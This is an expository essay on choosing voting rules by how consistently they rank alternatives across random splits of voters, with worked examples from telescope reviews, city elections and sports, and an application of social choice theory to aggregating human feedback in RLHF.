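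A group could avoid this failure by leaving plurality or veto off its list, though other lists may produce other failures. How much the group should worry depends partly on which rule it would otherwise use. Instant runoff, which many cities use to elect their officials, also breaks monotonicity.

### How often AbC breaks the two axioms

Berker and colleagues measured how often their implementation of AbC violates monotonicity and union consistency. For each of several numbers of alternatives between five and 20, they generated 500 profiles from each of five statistical models, with 100 voters per profile and complete rankings. The models included Mallows, Plackett-Luce, single-peaked preferences, and impartial culture, in which every ranking is equally likely. They also used 1,392 real elections with complete rankings, five to 20 alternatives and up to 1,000 voters. The candidate rules were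 plurality, veto, Borda, a rule that gives one point to each of a voter's top two alternatives, and a rule that gives one point for first place, none for last and half a point for every place in between.

With ten or more alternatives, violations of both axioms occurred less than 5% of the time and generally became rarer as the number of alternatives grew. The exception was monotonicity under impartial culture, where violations were more common. Reversal symmetry never failed, as the proof guarantees.

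Berker and colleagues suggest that impartial culture is different because it makes majority cycles as likely as possible. That may be part of the explanation, but none of the five candidate rules uses head-to-head majorities. A simpler explanation is that all neutral rules have nearly the same expected split distance on random ballots. A small change to the ballots, or a new sample of splits, can then change which rule the method picks, and the rules are likely to disagree about who comes first on such ballots.

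The low rates elsewhere are encouraging, but the monotonicity test was fairly mild. For each profile, Berker and colleagues took the alternative that AbC's chosen rule ranked first, moved it up on 20% to 80% of the ballots, and checked whether its rank changed. A winner that gains that much support should be hard to dislodge. The test would have missed the ten-voter failure because that failure affected the alternative in second place. A harder test would raise lower-ranked alternatives by one position on a few ballots, in elections where two rules have almost equal split distances.

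For union consistency, the experiment appears to have formed groups by splitting each electorate at random, which would make the two groups alike. Berker and colleagues' objection to the axiom concerns groups with different distributions, such as two districts or two types of reviewer, and violations may be more frequent there.

### Whether the axioms favour AbC

AbC's designers also chose the axioms, so we should expect it to do well on them. In the abstract of the conference version, Berker and colleagues write that AbC satisfies "several consistency-related axioms failed by a wide class of natural" rule picking rules. Their theorem proves that the class fails only one axiom, plurality-shuffling consistency. Welfare-maximising pickers can satisfy reversal symmetry with a suitable utility function, and any picker preserves the properties that pass from the candidate rules to the resulting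 rule.

Plurality-shuffling consistency is also the only axiom without a precedent in earlier work, and it comes closest to describing what AbC does. It favors pickers that ignore positions containing only noise, and split distance measures noise. Of the two axioms with precedents, AbC satisfies the one based on Saari's and fails the one based on Young's.

Someone who cared more about welfare could write an axiom that reverses the comparison. It might require that the picker never return a rule if every voter prefers another candidate rule's result. Suppose all the voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*, and the candidate rules are Borda and reverse Borda. Any reasonable welfare-maximising picker returns Borda. AbC returns both rules because they have the same split distance, even though reverse Borda puts everybody's last choice first. The group could prevent this by leaving reverse Borda off the list,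 but AbC doesn't exclude it on its own.

Berker and colleagues published two requirements that AbC fails, and proved that no picker could meet them without giving up something that AbC has. These proofs are correct whoever wrote the axioms, and anyone designing a picker can use them to rule out impossible combinations. Like AbC, the hybrid that maximises welfare first and uses AbC to break ties satisfies reversal symmetry and plurality-shuffling consistency, so a group that accepts both axioms still has to decide how much it values repeatable results compared with satisfied voters. Berker and colleagues argue for repeatability by pointing to peer review, clustering and statistical estimation, and the case for AbC depends more on those arguments than on its axioms.

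## Running the method on real ballots

An analyst can run AbC on a laptop if the list of rules is short and each rule is quick to compute. Each split needs two counts per rule, one for each side, so nine rules and ten splits take 180 counts. Berker and colleagues ran all their experiments on a 2022 laptop, and each experiment took between half an hour and three hours.

The method can be harder to run when a rule is slow to compute or the list of rules to compare is infinite. The Kemeny rule, for example, requires finding the best of all possible rankings, and 20 alternatives can be ranked in about 2.4 billion billion ways. There are infinitely many positional scoring rules because second place can be worth any amount from zero to one point, so a group that wants the most consistent one has to search for it.

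### Why the search is hard

Berker and colleagues proved that the search is hard even when voters give complete rankings and are split only once, into equal halves. Deciding whether any positional scoring rule returns the same ranking on both halves, without ties, is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

The proof turns a standard hard problem, 3SAT, into an election. A 3SAT puzzle has variables that can each be true or false, and clauses such as "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₂ is false, or *x*₃ is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause. In the election, the scoring rule represents each variable by the gap *g* between the points for one position and the next. A large gap means true and a tiny gap means false.

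Suppose there are three variables, and the election contains a pair of alternatives, *a* and *b*, for each one. Among the first half of the voters, *a* leads *b* by 1 − 7*g* points, and among the second half by 1 − 49*g* points. The halves agree about the pair only if *g* is below 1/49 or above 1/7, so a rule with perfect agreement must make every variable clearly false or clearly true.

Each clause has its own pair, *c* and *d*. On the first half, *c* leads *d* by one point under every scoring rule. On the second half, *c* starts one point behind, and each condition in the clause adds something to its score:

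| Condition | Amount added | If *g* is below 1/49 (false) | If *g* is above 1/7 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| variable is true | 14*g* | less than 2/7 | more than 2 |
| variable is false | 2 − 14*g* | more than 12/7 | less than 0 |

If all three conditions fail, together they add less than 6/7, so *c* stays behind and the halves disagree. If at least one holds, *c* can take the lead, for instance when every true variable has a gap of 1/6 and every false one has a gap of 1/98. Extra voters and alternatives complete the ballots and keep every other pair in the same order on both halves. A scoring rule with perfect agreement therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

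The result also rules out a guaranteed approximation. A method that always came within ten times the lowest possible distance would have to return zero whenever zero was possible, and so would answer the hard question. Fitting a scoring rule to a partly known true ranking is also hard. Caragiannis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2016) studied that problem with crowdsourcing projects in mind in *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation*.

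This difficulty matters little for short ballots, and it arises for long ones only in the worst case. With three alternatives, the only free number is *w*, the value of second place. As *w* rises, each of the three pairs of alternatives can change order at most once on each half, so the analyst has at most six critical values to find and can test one *w* in each interval between them.

### Searching anyway

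Berker and colleagues search by trial and error, using simulated annealing. The program starts from the points of a known rule, such as Borda, and changes one number at random. It discards any change that would give a lower position more points than a higher one. Otherwise it recalculates the average split distance and keeps the new points if the distance has fallen. It sometimes keeps a change that increases the distance, especially a small increase early on, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a list of points that no single change can improve. The program takes 500 steps from each known scoring rule in the experiment.

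Armstrong, Kabra and Mattei (2026) present the software as a free package in *Optimizing Voting Rules for Social Welfare and Beyond*. It works with any goal that an analyst can score. They restrict it to positional scoring rules because voters can read a list of points but can't see how a neural network reaches its result. The package can also use gradient descent, which follows the slope of the target downhill. According to PyPI's *Optimal Voting Package*, early experiments with gradient descent gave results of similar quality but needed more computing. Split distance is also hard to use with this method because it stays flat as the points change, then jumps when two alternatives swap places. The analyst would have to smooth it first to create a slope to follow.

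Berker and colleagues score the optimised points on the same splits that the program used to find them, a weakness that the comparison of fixed rules doesn't share. Suppose 500 rules all had a true split distance of 0.30, and measuring each on ten splits gave a standard error of 0.01. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the 500 measurements would be about 0.27, and the rule that produced it would wrongly look better than the others. Successive steps of a search produce similar rules, so their errors are far from independent and the bias should be smaller, but it always makes the optimised rule look more consistent than it is. Armstrong and colleagues write that the optimised rules were "significantly outperforming others" on consistency. That is too strong, both because of this bias and because the gains in several of the experiments below were small or rare.

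Held-out splits would measure the bias. The analyst finds the points using one set of splits, then scores every rule on a fresh set. If the optimised rule keeps its lead, the lead was not due to luck in the first draw. This is enough for a group that will use the rule only on these ballots, because AbC's definition concerns the average over all splits of the given profile. A group that wants a rule for later years needs a stricter test, since both sets of splits contain the same voters. It should find the points using some of the voters and measure the split distance on the others, or fit on past elections and test on a later one.

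### How many splits are enough

Berker and colleagues usually used ten splits and found that using more gave "qualitatively identical results". They left a theoretical bound on the number of splits to future work, but an analyst can check whether a given number is enough by computing the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the distances divided by the square root of the number of splits.

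In the telescope experiment described next, 1,000 splits gave standard errors of about 0.001. The standard deviation was therefore about 0.03, and ten splits would have given a standard error of about 0.01. That is enough to separate two rules that differ by 0.08, but not two that differ by 0.005.

It is better to calculate the difference between two rules on each split and find the standard error of those differences. A split that happens to divide the voters awkwardly tends to hurt both rules, and subtracting removes the shared part. To make a gap twice its standard error, the analyst needs roughly

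(2 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ gap)² splits.

If two rules' distances each had a standard deviation of 0.03 and were unrelated, detecting a gap of 0.005 would take nearly 300 splits. If the differences between their distances had a standard deviation of only 0.01, it would take 16. A group worried about manipulation can announce this calculation and a maximum number of splits in advance, instead of fixing the exact number.

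Ten splits are least informative when disagreement is rare. If a rule's two sides differ in 10% of all splits, they will agree in all ten about 35% of the time, and the analyst will record a distance of zero. If they differ in 25% of all splits, the chance of this is still more than 5%.

Running more splits makes the average for these ballots more precise, but it adds no voters. Even if the standard error were zero, we would not know whether the same rule would be the most consistent for another group of reviewers.

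### Telescope proposals with marks

The first real data set comes from an experiment in which 136 astronomers marked proposals for observing time. Berker and colleagues kept the 119 proposals with six to eight marks, split each proposal's marks equally into two groups, and compared ways of combining the marks into a score. They divided the distance between the two groups' rankings by the largest possible distance, so 0 means that the rankings are the same, and pure noise would average 0.5.

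| Method | Average distance over 1,000 splits |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.364 |
| Geometric mean | 0.369 |
| Median | 0.371 |
| Trimmed mean (without the highest and lowest mark) | 0.371 |
| Maximum | 0.409 |
| Minimum | 0.444 |

The standard errors are all 0.001, so the arithmetic mean's lead over the geometric mean is probably real, but it is tiny. The 119 proposals form 7,021 pairs, and a gap of 0.005 amounts to about 35 of them. The gap between the arithmetic mean and the maximum is about 316 pairs. Berker and colleagues consider this larger gap relevant in practice because panels often favour a proposal that has one enthusiastic champion, which is roughly what the maximum does. Their result shows that such a panel's ranking depends heavily on who reads each proposal. A funder who wants to back unusual ideas might accept that dependence.

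The median and the trimmed mean have the same score because each half has only three or four marks per proposal. Removing the highest and lowest of three marks leaves the middle one, and removing them from four leaves the middle two, whose average is the median. The table therefore compares five different methods, not six. The two would differ on the full set of six to eight marks, but this experiment can't show which is better there.

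Even the arithmetic mean is closer to pure noise than to perfect agreement. Switching from the worst formula to the best reduces the disagreement by 0.08, to 0.364. The astronomers would probably gain more from collecting extra marks than from refining the formula further.

### Telescope proposals with rankings

Berker and colleagues compared rules on two rounds of Atacama telescope proposals, the round of 1,635 and another of 1,729. Both rounds had as many reviewers as proposals, and each reviewer ranked ten. Borda, the Plackett-Luce estimator and the optimised points had very similar split distances in both rounds. They suggest that these distances were already as low as the noise in the ballots and the splits allowed. If so, the observatory has little to gain from looking for a better scoring rule. Borda is the easiest of the three to explain.

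Rules that use more of each ballot did better. Plurality and veto each separate one place from the other nine. Giving a point to each of the top two places did better than either, and so did rewarding first place and penalising last. Borda, which distinguishes all ten places, did better still. With about five rankings of each proposal on each side, most proposals have no first places and tie at zero under plurality.

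Kemeny did notably worse than the leaders, although it had been the most consistent rule on artificial Mallows ballots. This may be partly because the solver had only 15 minutes per split. Berker and colleagues used the best ranking it had found by then, which may not have been the Kemeny ranking. The ballots are also very sparse. About 818 reviewers on one side, each comparing 45 pairs, can cover less than 3% of the 1.3 million pairs of proposals, whereas half of the voters in the artificial elections could cover up to 45% of the pairs. With so few comparisons, a huge number of rankings may fit the real ballots almost equally well, and the solver can pick different ones for the two sides for reasons unrelated to the proposals. The observatory has good reason to avoid Kemeny for this task, but the experiment is little evidence of how Kemeny would do on a short ballot that everyone completes.

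The observatory's staff had considered changing Borda to discard each proposal's best and worst rank, to limit the influence of eccentric reviewers. Berker and colleagues found that this increased disagreement, and by much more than it had on artificial ballots. Their test was somewhat unfair, because they trimmed each side separately. A proposal with five rankings on a side lost two of them, or 40%, whereas trimming all ten rankings together removes only 20%. Discarding one extreme ranking from each side would be closer to what the staff had considered. Still, anyone who wants to trim now has to justify it, since the usual argument for trimming is that it makes results more reliable.

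Anyone repeating this experiment should score each proposal by its average points per ranking, not its total points. Otherwise a proposal with six rankings on one side and four on the other will do better on the first side just because more people read it there.

### City elections

Berker and colleagues also ran AbC on American local elections from 2008 to 2012, all of which used instant runoff. To compare full rankings, they treated instant runoff as ranking the candidates in reverse order of elimination. They report 25 elections, each with between 2,477 and 262,312 voters. The table shows the eight they single out.

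| Election | Voters | Candidates | Split distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley council, district 7 (2010) | 4,173 | 4 | low under every rule |
| San Leandro council, district 4 (2012) | 23,236 | 5 | low under every rule |
| San Francisco mayor (2011) | 194,530 | 25 | low under no rule |
| San Francisco supervisors, district 10 (2010) | 18,001 | 22 | low under no rule |
| San Francisco supervisors, district 6 (2010) | 21,188 | 15 | low under no rule |
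| Aspen council (2009) | 2,477 | 11 | highest under instant runoff |
| San Francisco supervisors, district 9 (2008) | 26,634 | 8 | highest under instant runoff |
| San Francisco supervisors, district 1 (2008) | 28,777 | 10 | highest under instant runoff |

Of the 37 elections, Berker and colleagues set aside ten in which every rule had a split distance of zero and two Minneapolis elections, with 379 and 477 candidates, in which the distances were exceptionally high. At least one rule scored zero in 21 of the remaining 25 elections, and in 31 of all 37.

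No single rule achieved this everywhere, and Berker and colleagues take this variety to confirm that different rules suit different settings. They may be right, but chance could produce much the same pattern. Suppose six rules were equally consistent, each with a one-in-ten chance that the two sides of a split would differ. If the rules' errors were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one rule had a perfect record over ten splits, and luck alone would decide which. The errors were not independent, because all the rules faced the same splits, but the rule with the perfect record in each election still needs checking. Running a few thousand splits on each election would show whether the same rule stays ahead.

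A long ballot makes a perfect score rare, as Berker and colleagues point out, because it has more pairs of candidates to compare. Four candidates form six pairs and 25 form 300. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of coming out in opposite orders, the two sides would match completely in 94% of splits with four candidates but in only 5% with 25. The extra pairs alone can't explain why the long ballots also had higher distances, because the researchers divide each distance by its maximum, and in this example the average after dividing is 0.01 either way. A likelier reason is that elections with many candidates have many unpopular ones, separated by a few votes, whose order changes with almost any split.

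This weakens the case against instant runoff. The rule eliminates the weakest candidates first, and a few ballots can decide which of them goes, so the bottom of its ranking may be unstable even if the winner is secure. A city filling a single office would need to compare the rules by 0-1 loss before deciding whether to replace instant runoff.

### Races and medal events as voters

Berker and colleagues used Formula One results from 1991 to 2018, treating each race as a ballot and each season as a profile. They removed races and drivers until every remaining driver had taken part in every remaining race, which left about 14 races and 21 drivers in an average season. The sport used three different points scales in this period.

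| Seasons | Points, from first place down |
|---|---|
| 1991–2002 | 10, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2003–2009 | 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2010–2018 | 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1 |

Berker and colleagues first tested each scale on the seasons that used it, and each new scale was more consistent than the one before. But the seasons differed as well as the scales, and several other rules also had lower distances in the later years, so the races themselves had become easier to rank consistently. Berker and colleagues then applied every scale to every period. The newer scales were more consistent in all three periods, which is good evidence that both changes of scale helped.

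One reason is that each change gave points to more drivers. In a half-season of seven races, at most seven drivers can win, so under plurality at least 13 of 20 drivers tie at zero. Those 13 drivers form 78 of the 190 pairs. Each tied pair adds half a point, so these ties alone bring the split distance to at least 0.2, even without any real disagreement. Awarding points down to tenth place separates more of the slower drivers. This improves the full ranking, though it may do little to decide the title.

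Borda gives every finishing place a different score, yet it did worse than the recent scales. Mechanical failures may partly explain this. Suppose a driver in a field of 20 wins one race and breaks down in the next, finishing last, while another comes tenth in both. Borda puts the second driver ahead by 20 points to 19, but under the 2010 scale the winner leads by 25 to 2. Under Borda, one breakdown can cancel a win, so fast drivers will rank differently depending on which half of the season they break down in.

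The optimised points did slightly better than the official scales, but some of that advantage may come from fitting noise. With 20 drivers, a scale has 18 adjustable numbers once first place is fixed at 1 and last place at 0, and a typical season has only about 14 races. Optimising the points on some seasons and testing them on others would show how much of the advantage is real.

Berker and colleagues used every Summer and Winter Olympic medal event from 1896 to 2016. Each event is a ballot that ranks the countries winning gold, silver and bronze, and each year's results form one profile. A country can appear twice on a ballot, and it then gets points for both places. Jamaica, for example, won a gold and two silvers in the women's 100 metres in 2008. Giving one point for every medal, whatever its colour, led to much less disagreement than the standard voting rules did. The search for optimised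 points rarely improved on it.

A plain medal count does well because it uses more results. Suppose one country wins six golds and nothing else, while another wins five golds, five silvers and five bronzes, each in a different event. The usual table ranks countries by golds and breaks ties by silvers, so it puts the first country ahead. But with a lead of only one gold, the first country can't have more golds on both sides of a split. On one side, the second country has at least as many, and its silvers will nearly always break a tie in its favour, so the two sides almost always disagree. By total medals, the second country leads by 15 to 6, and the sides give opposite orders in less than 3% of splits.

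In their conference slides, Berker and colleagues ask whether three golds are better than five silvers. Split distance can't answer that, because it favours counting bronzes equally just for the extra medals this gives it to count, and would do so even if everyone agreed that a gold was worth ten bronzes. A group that has settled the relative value of medals can use AbC to see how reliable the resulting table is, but it has no reason to base those values on reliability.

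All these sporting results also depend on treating events as interchangeable voters. *Aggregating Quantitative Relative Judgments* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a race can count as a judgment on the contestants' relative abilities. A random split also assumes that any race could stand in for any other. But teams develop their cars during a season, and some tracks suit some cars. A random split scatters early and late races across both sides, so steady improvement by one team shows up only as noise. Comparing the first half of the season with the second would reveal it. At the Olympics, the same swimmers may enter several events, and a random split puts some of those events on each side, so the sides agree partly because they contain the same athletes. Splitting by sport would be a harder test, and probably a better one for a table meant to measure a country's general sporting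 strength.

Changing a points scale can also change how people compete. A driver who leads the championship may settle for second place if second is worth 80% of a win, as it was from 2003, but not if it is worth 60%. Applying a new scale to old races shows how it would have ranked drivers who were competing under the old scale.

### A competition with a different goal

IJCAI's 2024 contest, *The 2nd Computational Social Choice Competition*, gave no credit for consistency. Teams uploaded code for a voting rule, and a server ran it on artificial profiles. The prizes were for the four entries that gave voters the highest total utility while satisfying six axioms: anonymity, neutrality, monotonicity, unanimity, Pareto and non-imposition, which requires that every alternative can win on some profile. The entry by Berker and colleagues reached 99.71% of the utility of a rival built to maximise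 utility.

AbC's place among the four winners is a good sign that choosing a rule for its consistency need not leave voters much worse off. It is less reassuring about monotonicity, which AbC can violate. Either the entry's list of candidate rules avoided the problem, or it didn't arise in the artificial profiles.

The percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on where the utility scale starts. Suppose each voter's utility in the nine-voter election is the winner's Borda points on that voter's ballot. Alternative *b* gives the voters 11 points in total and *a* gives them 8, so *a* has 73% of the best possible utility. Adding ten points to every voter's utility, whoever wins, raises the totals to 101 and 98. Alternative *a* then has 97%, although nobody's preferences have changed. A winner drawn at random would give an average total of 99, so an alternative with 97% of the best possible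 utility can be worse than a random choice.

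## Choosing a rule for human feedback that trains AI

Developers of language models pay people, usually called annotators, to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. When annotators disagree, the training method has to settle the disagreement, so it acts as a voting rule even if nobody chose it as one. A few annotators stand in for everyone who will use the model, so it matters whether different annotators would have produced a different model.

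### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

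Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))).

An annotator is equally likely to choose either of two responses with equal scores, and has a 73% chance of choosing a response that leads by one point. Developers look for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. This maximum likelihood estimator treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a single scale of quality.

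In voting terms, the annotators are the voters and the possible answers to a prompt are the alternatives. Unlike voters in an election, each annotator sees only a tiny sample of the alternatives, and the reward model must also score answers to prompts that no annotator has seen. To make the voting rule easier to identify, we first ignore both complications and suppose that every annotator compares every pair of answers to one prompt and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

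### Why the usual fit ranks answers like Borda

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the fitted scores then put the answers in exactly the Borda order. Part of the result goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournaments. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average share of wins equals its actual share. A higher score means a higher predicted share, so the answers that won more often have higher scores. An answer's share of wins against all its rivals is its Borda count divided by a constant.

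Suppose five annotators judge three answers. Three rank them *a*, *b*, *c* and two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. A majority puts *a* first, but Borda gives *b* 7 points, *a* 6 and *c* 2. The Bradley-Terry scores are 0.31 for *b*, 0 for *a* and −1.24 for *c*.

| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| *a* better than *b* | 60% | 42% |
| *a* better than *c* | 60% | 78% |
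| *b* better than *c* | 100% | 82% |

The predictions match the average win rates in the data (*a* wins 60% of its comparisons in both), but they give the wrong winner between *a* and *b*. No set of scores can reproduce all three percentages, and *b*'s unanimous win over *c* gives *b* a higher score than *a*.

Further training can turn a small lead in score into a large lead in frequency. In the idealised version of RLHF, the trained model produces an answer with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(*s* × score), where a larger *s* means a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to give *a* and *b*, the trained model gives *b* about 1.4 times as often as *a* at *s* = 1, and about 21 times as often at *s* = 10.

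Whether Borda's choice is a mistake depends on what the model is meant to do. All five rank *b* first or second, while two rank *a* last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and mention the old criticism that this rewards blandness.

The developers may not know which rule they have chosen. Many collect several judgments on each pair and, as routine data cleaning, keep only the majority verdict before fitting the reward model. *a* then beats both rivals and *b* beats *c*, so the model ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, and the winner changes. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) shows that keeping only the majority verdict turns the implicit rule into Copeland's. It also discards the difference between a 3–2 verdict and a unanimous one.

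The choice of answers to compare can also change the winner. If the developers add a paraphrase of *a* that every annotator ranks just below *a*, Borda gives *a* 11 points and *b* 9, so *a* now wins without the majority step. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. Someone still has to decide how to measure the similarity between two answers.

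### Treating the fit as a choice of rule

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should make these choices openly, with help from social choice theory. They call fitting one reward model to diverse people's judgments a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". They add that, besides the formula, developers must decide whose feedback to collect, what form it should take, and whether the result should be one answer, several answers, or a probability for each.

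Constitutional AI raises the same questions, because someone has to write the principles that another model uses to judge answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers' technical reports often state only part of the justification for such decisions, or none.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, then asked what happens when the answers' scores can't be set independently. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. They studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of known features and each annotator's ranking also comes from some weighted sum. They proved that Bradley-Terry and a broad family of methods that minimise a similar loss can rank two answers against a unanimous preference, which violates Pareto optimality. These methods can also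 violate pairwise majority consistency, even when some weighted sum could produce the majority ranking.

A preference that all annotators share can still lose. Suppose the features are length and accuracy. All five annotators value accuracy, but three like long answers and two dislike them. The first three score an answer as length + 2 × accuracy, and the other two as −length + 2 × accuracy.

| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Fitted score |
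|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x* | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| *y* | 1 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| *z* | 10 | 1 | 0.57 |

Everyone prefers *y* to *x* because *y* is more accurate and the two are otherwise the same. Yet the best Bradley-Terry fit gives length a weight of 0.24 and accuracy a weight of −1.81, so *x* scores higher than *y*. This happens because of *z*, which is ten times as long as *x* but beats each of the others by only three votes to two, so its score should be only moderately higher than theirs. A negative weight on accuracy, the only other feature, cancels most of *z*'s length advantage. *x* and *y* differ so little that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the proof also uses a unanimous preference between two almost identical answers.

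Ge and colleagues also proposed a rule that meets both axioms, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It chooses among the rankings that some weighted sum can produce and that agree with every unanimous preference. From these, it picks the ranking whose first answer has the highest Copeland score, breaking ties by the score of the second answer, and so on. Here it returns *z*, *y*, *x*, *w*, which is also the majority ranking.

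The theorem shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. They might be rarer in large reward models, which learn their own features, although Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that the failures can occur in richer reward models too. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violated the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model. The paper leaves open how to run the algorithm efficiently when there are many answers, and how to extend it beyond weighted sums.

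### What pairwise choices leave out

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study whether training on comparisons leaves people well off on average. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry formula. A number *β* sets how reliably those choices follow the user's utilities. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method delivers.

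Suppose *β* is 10 and there are two answers. For a tenth of users, *a* has utility 1 and *b* has utility 0. For the rest, *a* has utility 0 and *b* has utility 0.03. The second group barely cares, so its members choose *b* only 57% of the time. Overall, *b* wins 52% of comparisons, yet its average utility is 0.027, while *a*'s is 0.1. A method that returns *b* therefore provides about a quarter of the average utility that *a* would. Pooled comparisons can't reveal this problem, because *b* would also win 52% if everyone very slightly preferred it.

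Some distortion is therefore unavoidable. When each user supplies one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below about *β*/2 for large *β*. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about *β* even without a penalty for drifting. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially in *β*, and it has no upper bound if developers choose the pairs in certain ways.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, about *β*/2, with or without the penalty. Without using the scores, it trains a model whose answers people prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. The model usually trains against versions of itself. For one prompt and no penalty, the target is a maximal lottery, the random rule that does not lose on average in any head-to-head comparison. In the first five-annotator example, this lottery always gives *a*, the Condorcet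 winner.

This guarantee is a good argument for Nash learning if worst cases matter most, but it doesn't show that Nash learning would beat RLHF on typical data. Both methods return *b* in the two-answer example. Collecting better information may be more useful. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of annotator and how common each type is. Developers could then aim for high average utility or a more equal outcome.

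### Rules that give minorities a share

Nash learning can still ignore a large minority, since the two annotators who rank *a* last get *a* every time. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) start instead from a separate model of each person's preferences, a list of weights on features. They aim to combine these lists into one for repeated use, and they ask that a group making up 40% of the population agree with the resulting rankings on at least 40% of pairs, on average over time.

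The usual way to combine the lists is to average the weights. If 60% of people want exactly the opposite of what the other 40% want, the average points in the majority's direction, and the minority never gets its way. Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which treats each list as a direction and minimises the average squared angle to everyone's direction. When items are spread evenly in all directions, two lists that are *θ* degrees apart disagree on a share *θ*/180 of pairs. Suppose the two groups' directions are 170 degrees apart:

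| Method | Angle from the majority | Majority agrees | Minority agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 19° | 90% | 16% |
| Angular mean | 68° | 62% | 43% |

The angular mean provably meets the requirement whenever items are spread evenly in this way. On three real data sets, people's preferences were similar enough for every method to meet it. The angular mean did better than the ordinary average only on subsets selected for greater disagreement.

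The guarantee is also modest. A random ranking agrees with anybody on half of all pairs, so a 40% minority is guaranteed less agreement than a random ranking would give it. But the angular mean does prevent outcomes from going against the same people nearly every time.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, protect minorities with vetoes. They had in mind the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements for a divided group and picks one by Schulze's method, which follows majorities. Under their standard, a group of 30% of voters can block a statement if more than 70% of all statements are ones that every member of the group prefers to it. For a group with a share *t* of the voters, this threshold is 1 − *t*. A statement's critical epsilon is the smallest amount that must be added to the threshold so that no group can block the statement,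 so zero is the best value.

They tested the rules on six political topics. For each topic, they had a language model play 100 people with different backgrounds, write a statement for each, and rank all 100 statements from each person's point of view. They gave each rule only 20 voters and 20 statements, then measured its choice against the full set. The table shows the average critical epsilon. Veto by consumption, the rule in the first row, has voters use up their least favourite statements at equal speed until one remains.

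| Rule | Abortion | Trust in institutions | All six topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0014 | 0.0005 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0033 | 0.0047 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0050 | 0.0128 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0128 | 0.0337 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072 | 0.0180 |

Veto by consumption was bound to do well, because it always picks a statement that nobody in its sample can block. The order of the other rules is more informative, and Chooi and colleagues found the same order on real ballots. Plurality did worse than a random choice on every topic. The gap between Borda and Schulze is small. With 100 voters and 100 statements, the smallest critical epsilon above zero is 0.01, so Schulze's average of 0.0047 means that more than half of its choices were statements nobody could block.

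The result gives some support to the Borda-like rule already built into RLHF, at least for finding compromises, though the voters here were simulated.

Chooi and colleagues also disagree with the usual view of clones. Suppose a model drafts 99 neutral statements that voters regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a narrow majority prefers the insult, Schulze's method elects it, because the 99 count as one. Under the veto standard, the minority can easily block the insult because they prefer the other 99. The number of near-copies therefore affects the result under this standard, which is reasonable only if voters accept the source of the drafts as fair.

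### Splitting the annotators

AbC could be used to choose among all these rules. Berker and colleagues name RLHF as one of their motivations, arguing that the final model depends less on the choice of evaluators if the rule is robust to repetition. To test this, one would split the annotators in half at random, train a model on each half with each rule, and compare the results.

The analyst should divide the annotators rather than the comparisons. Suppose ten annotators each judge 1,000 pairs of a blunt and a tactful answer, and seven always prefer the blunt one. If the analyst splits the 10,000 comparisons at random, about 70% of each half will favour bluntness, and the halves will almost always agree. That agreement shows only that there were many comparisons. If the analyst instead splits the annotators into two groups of five, the groups will have opposite majorities in one-sixth of the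 possible splits.

Even that can be too reassuring. If the public were evenly divided between tact and bluntness, about a third of panels of ten would still favour one side by at least 7 to 3, and a new panel would be equally likely to lean either way.

The data must therefore record who made each judgment. Ideally, both halves judge the same prompts, so that a difference between prompts isn't mistaken for a difference between people.

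Comparing reward models takes less compute. Each one ranks the same answers to new prompts, and the analyst averages the Kendall tau distance between the rankings. Rankings are safer to compare than raw scores because two reward models may use different scales. Five rules and ten splits require 100 fits, which is feasible for small reward models. Nash learning produces no scores, so the analyst would have to compare how often each trained model prefers each answer.

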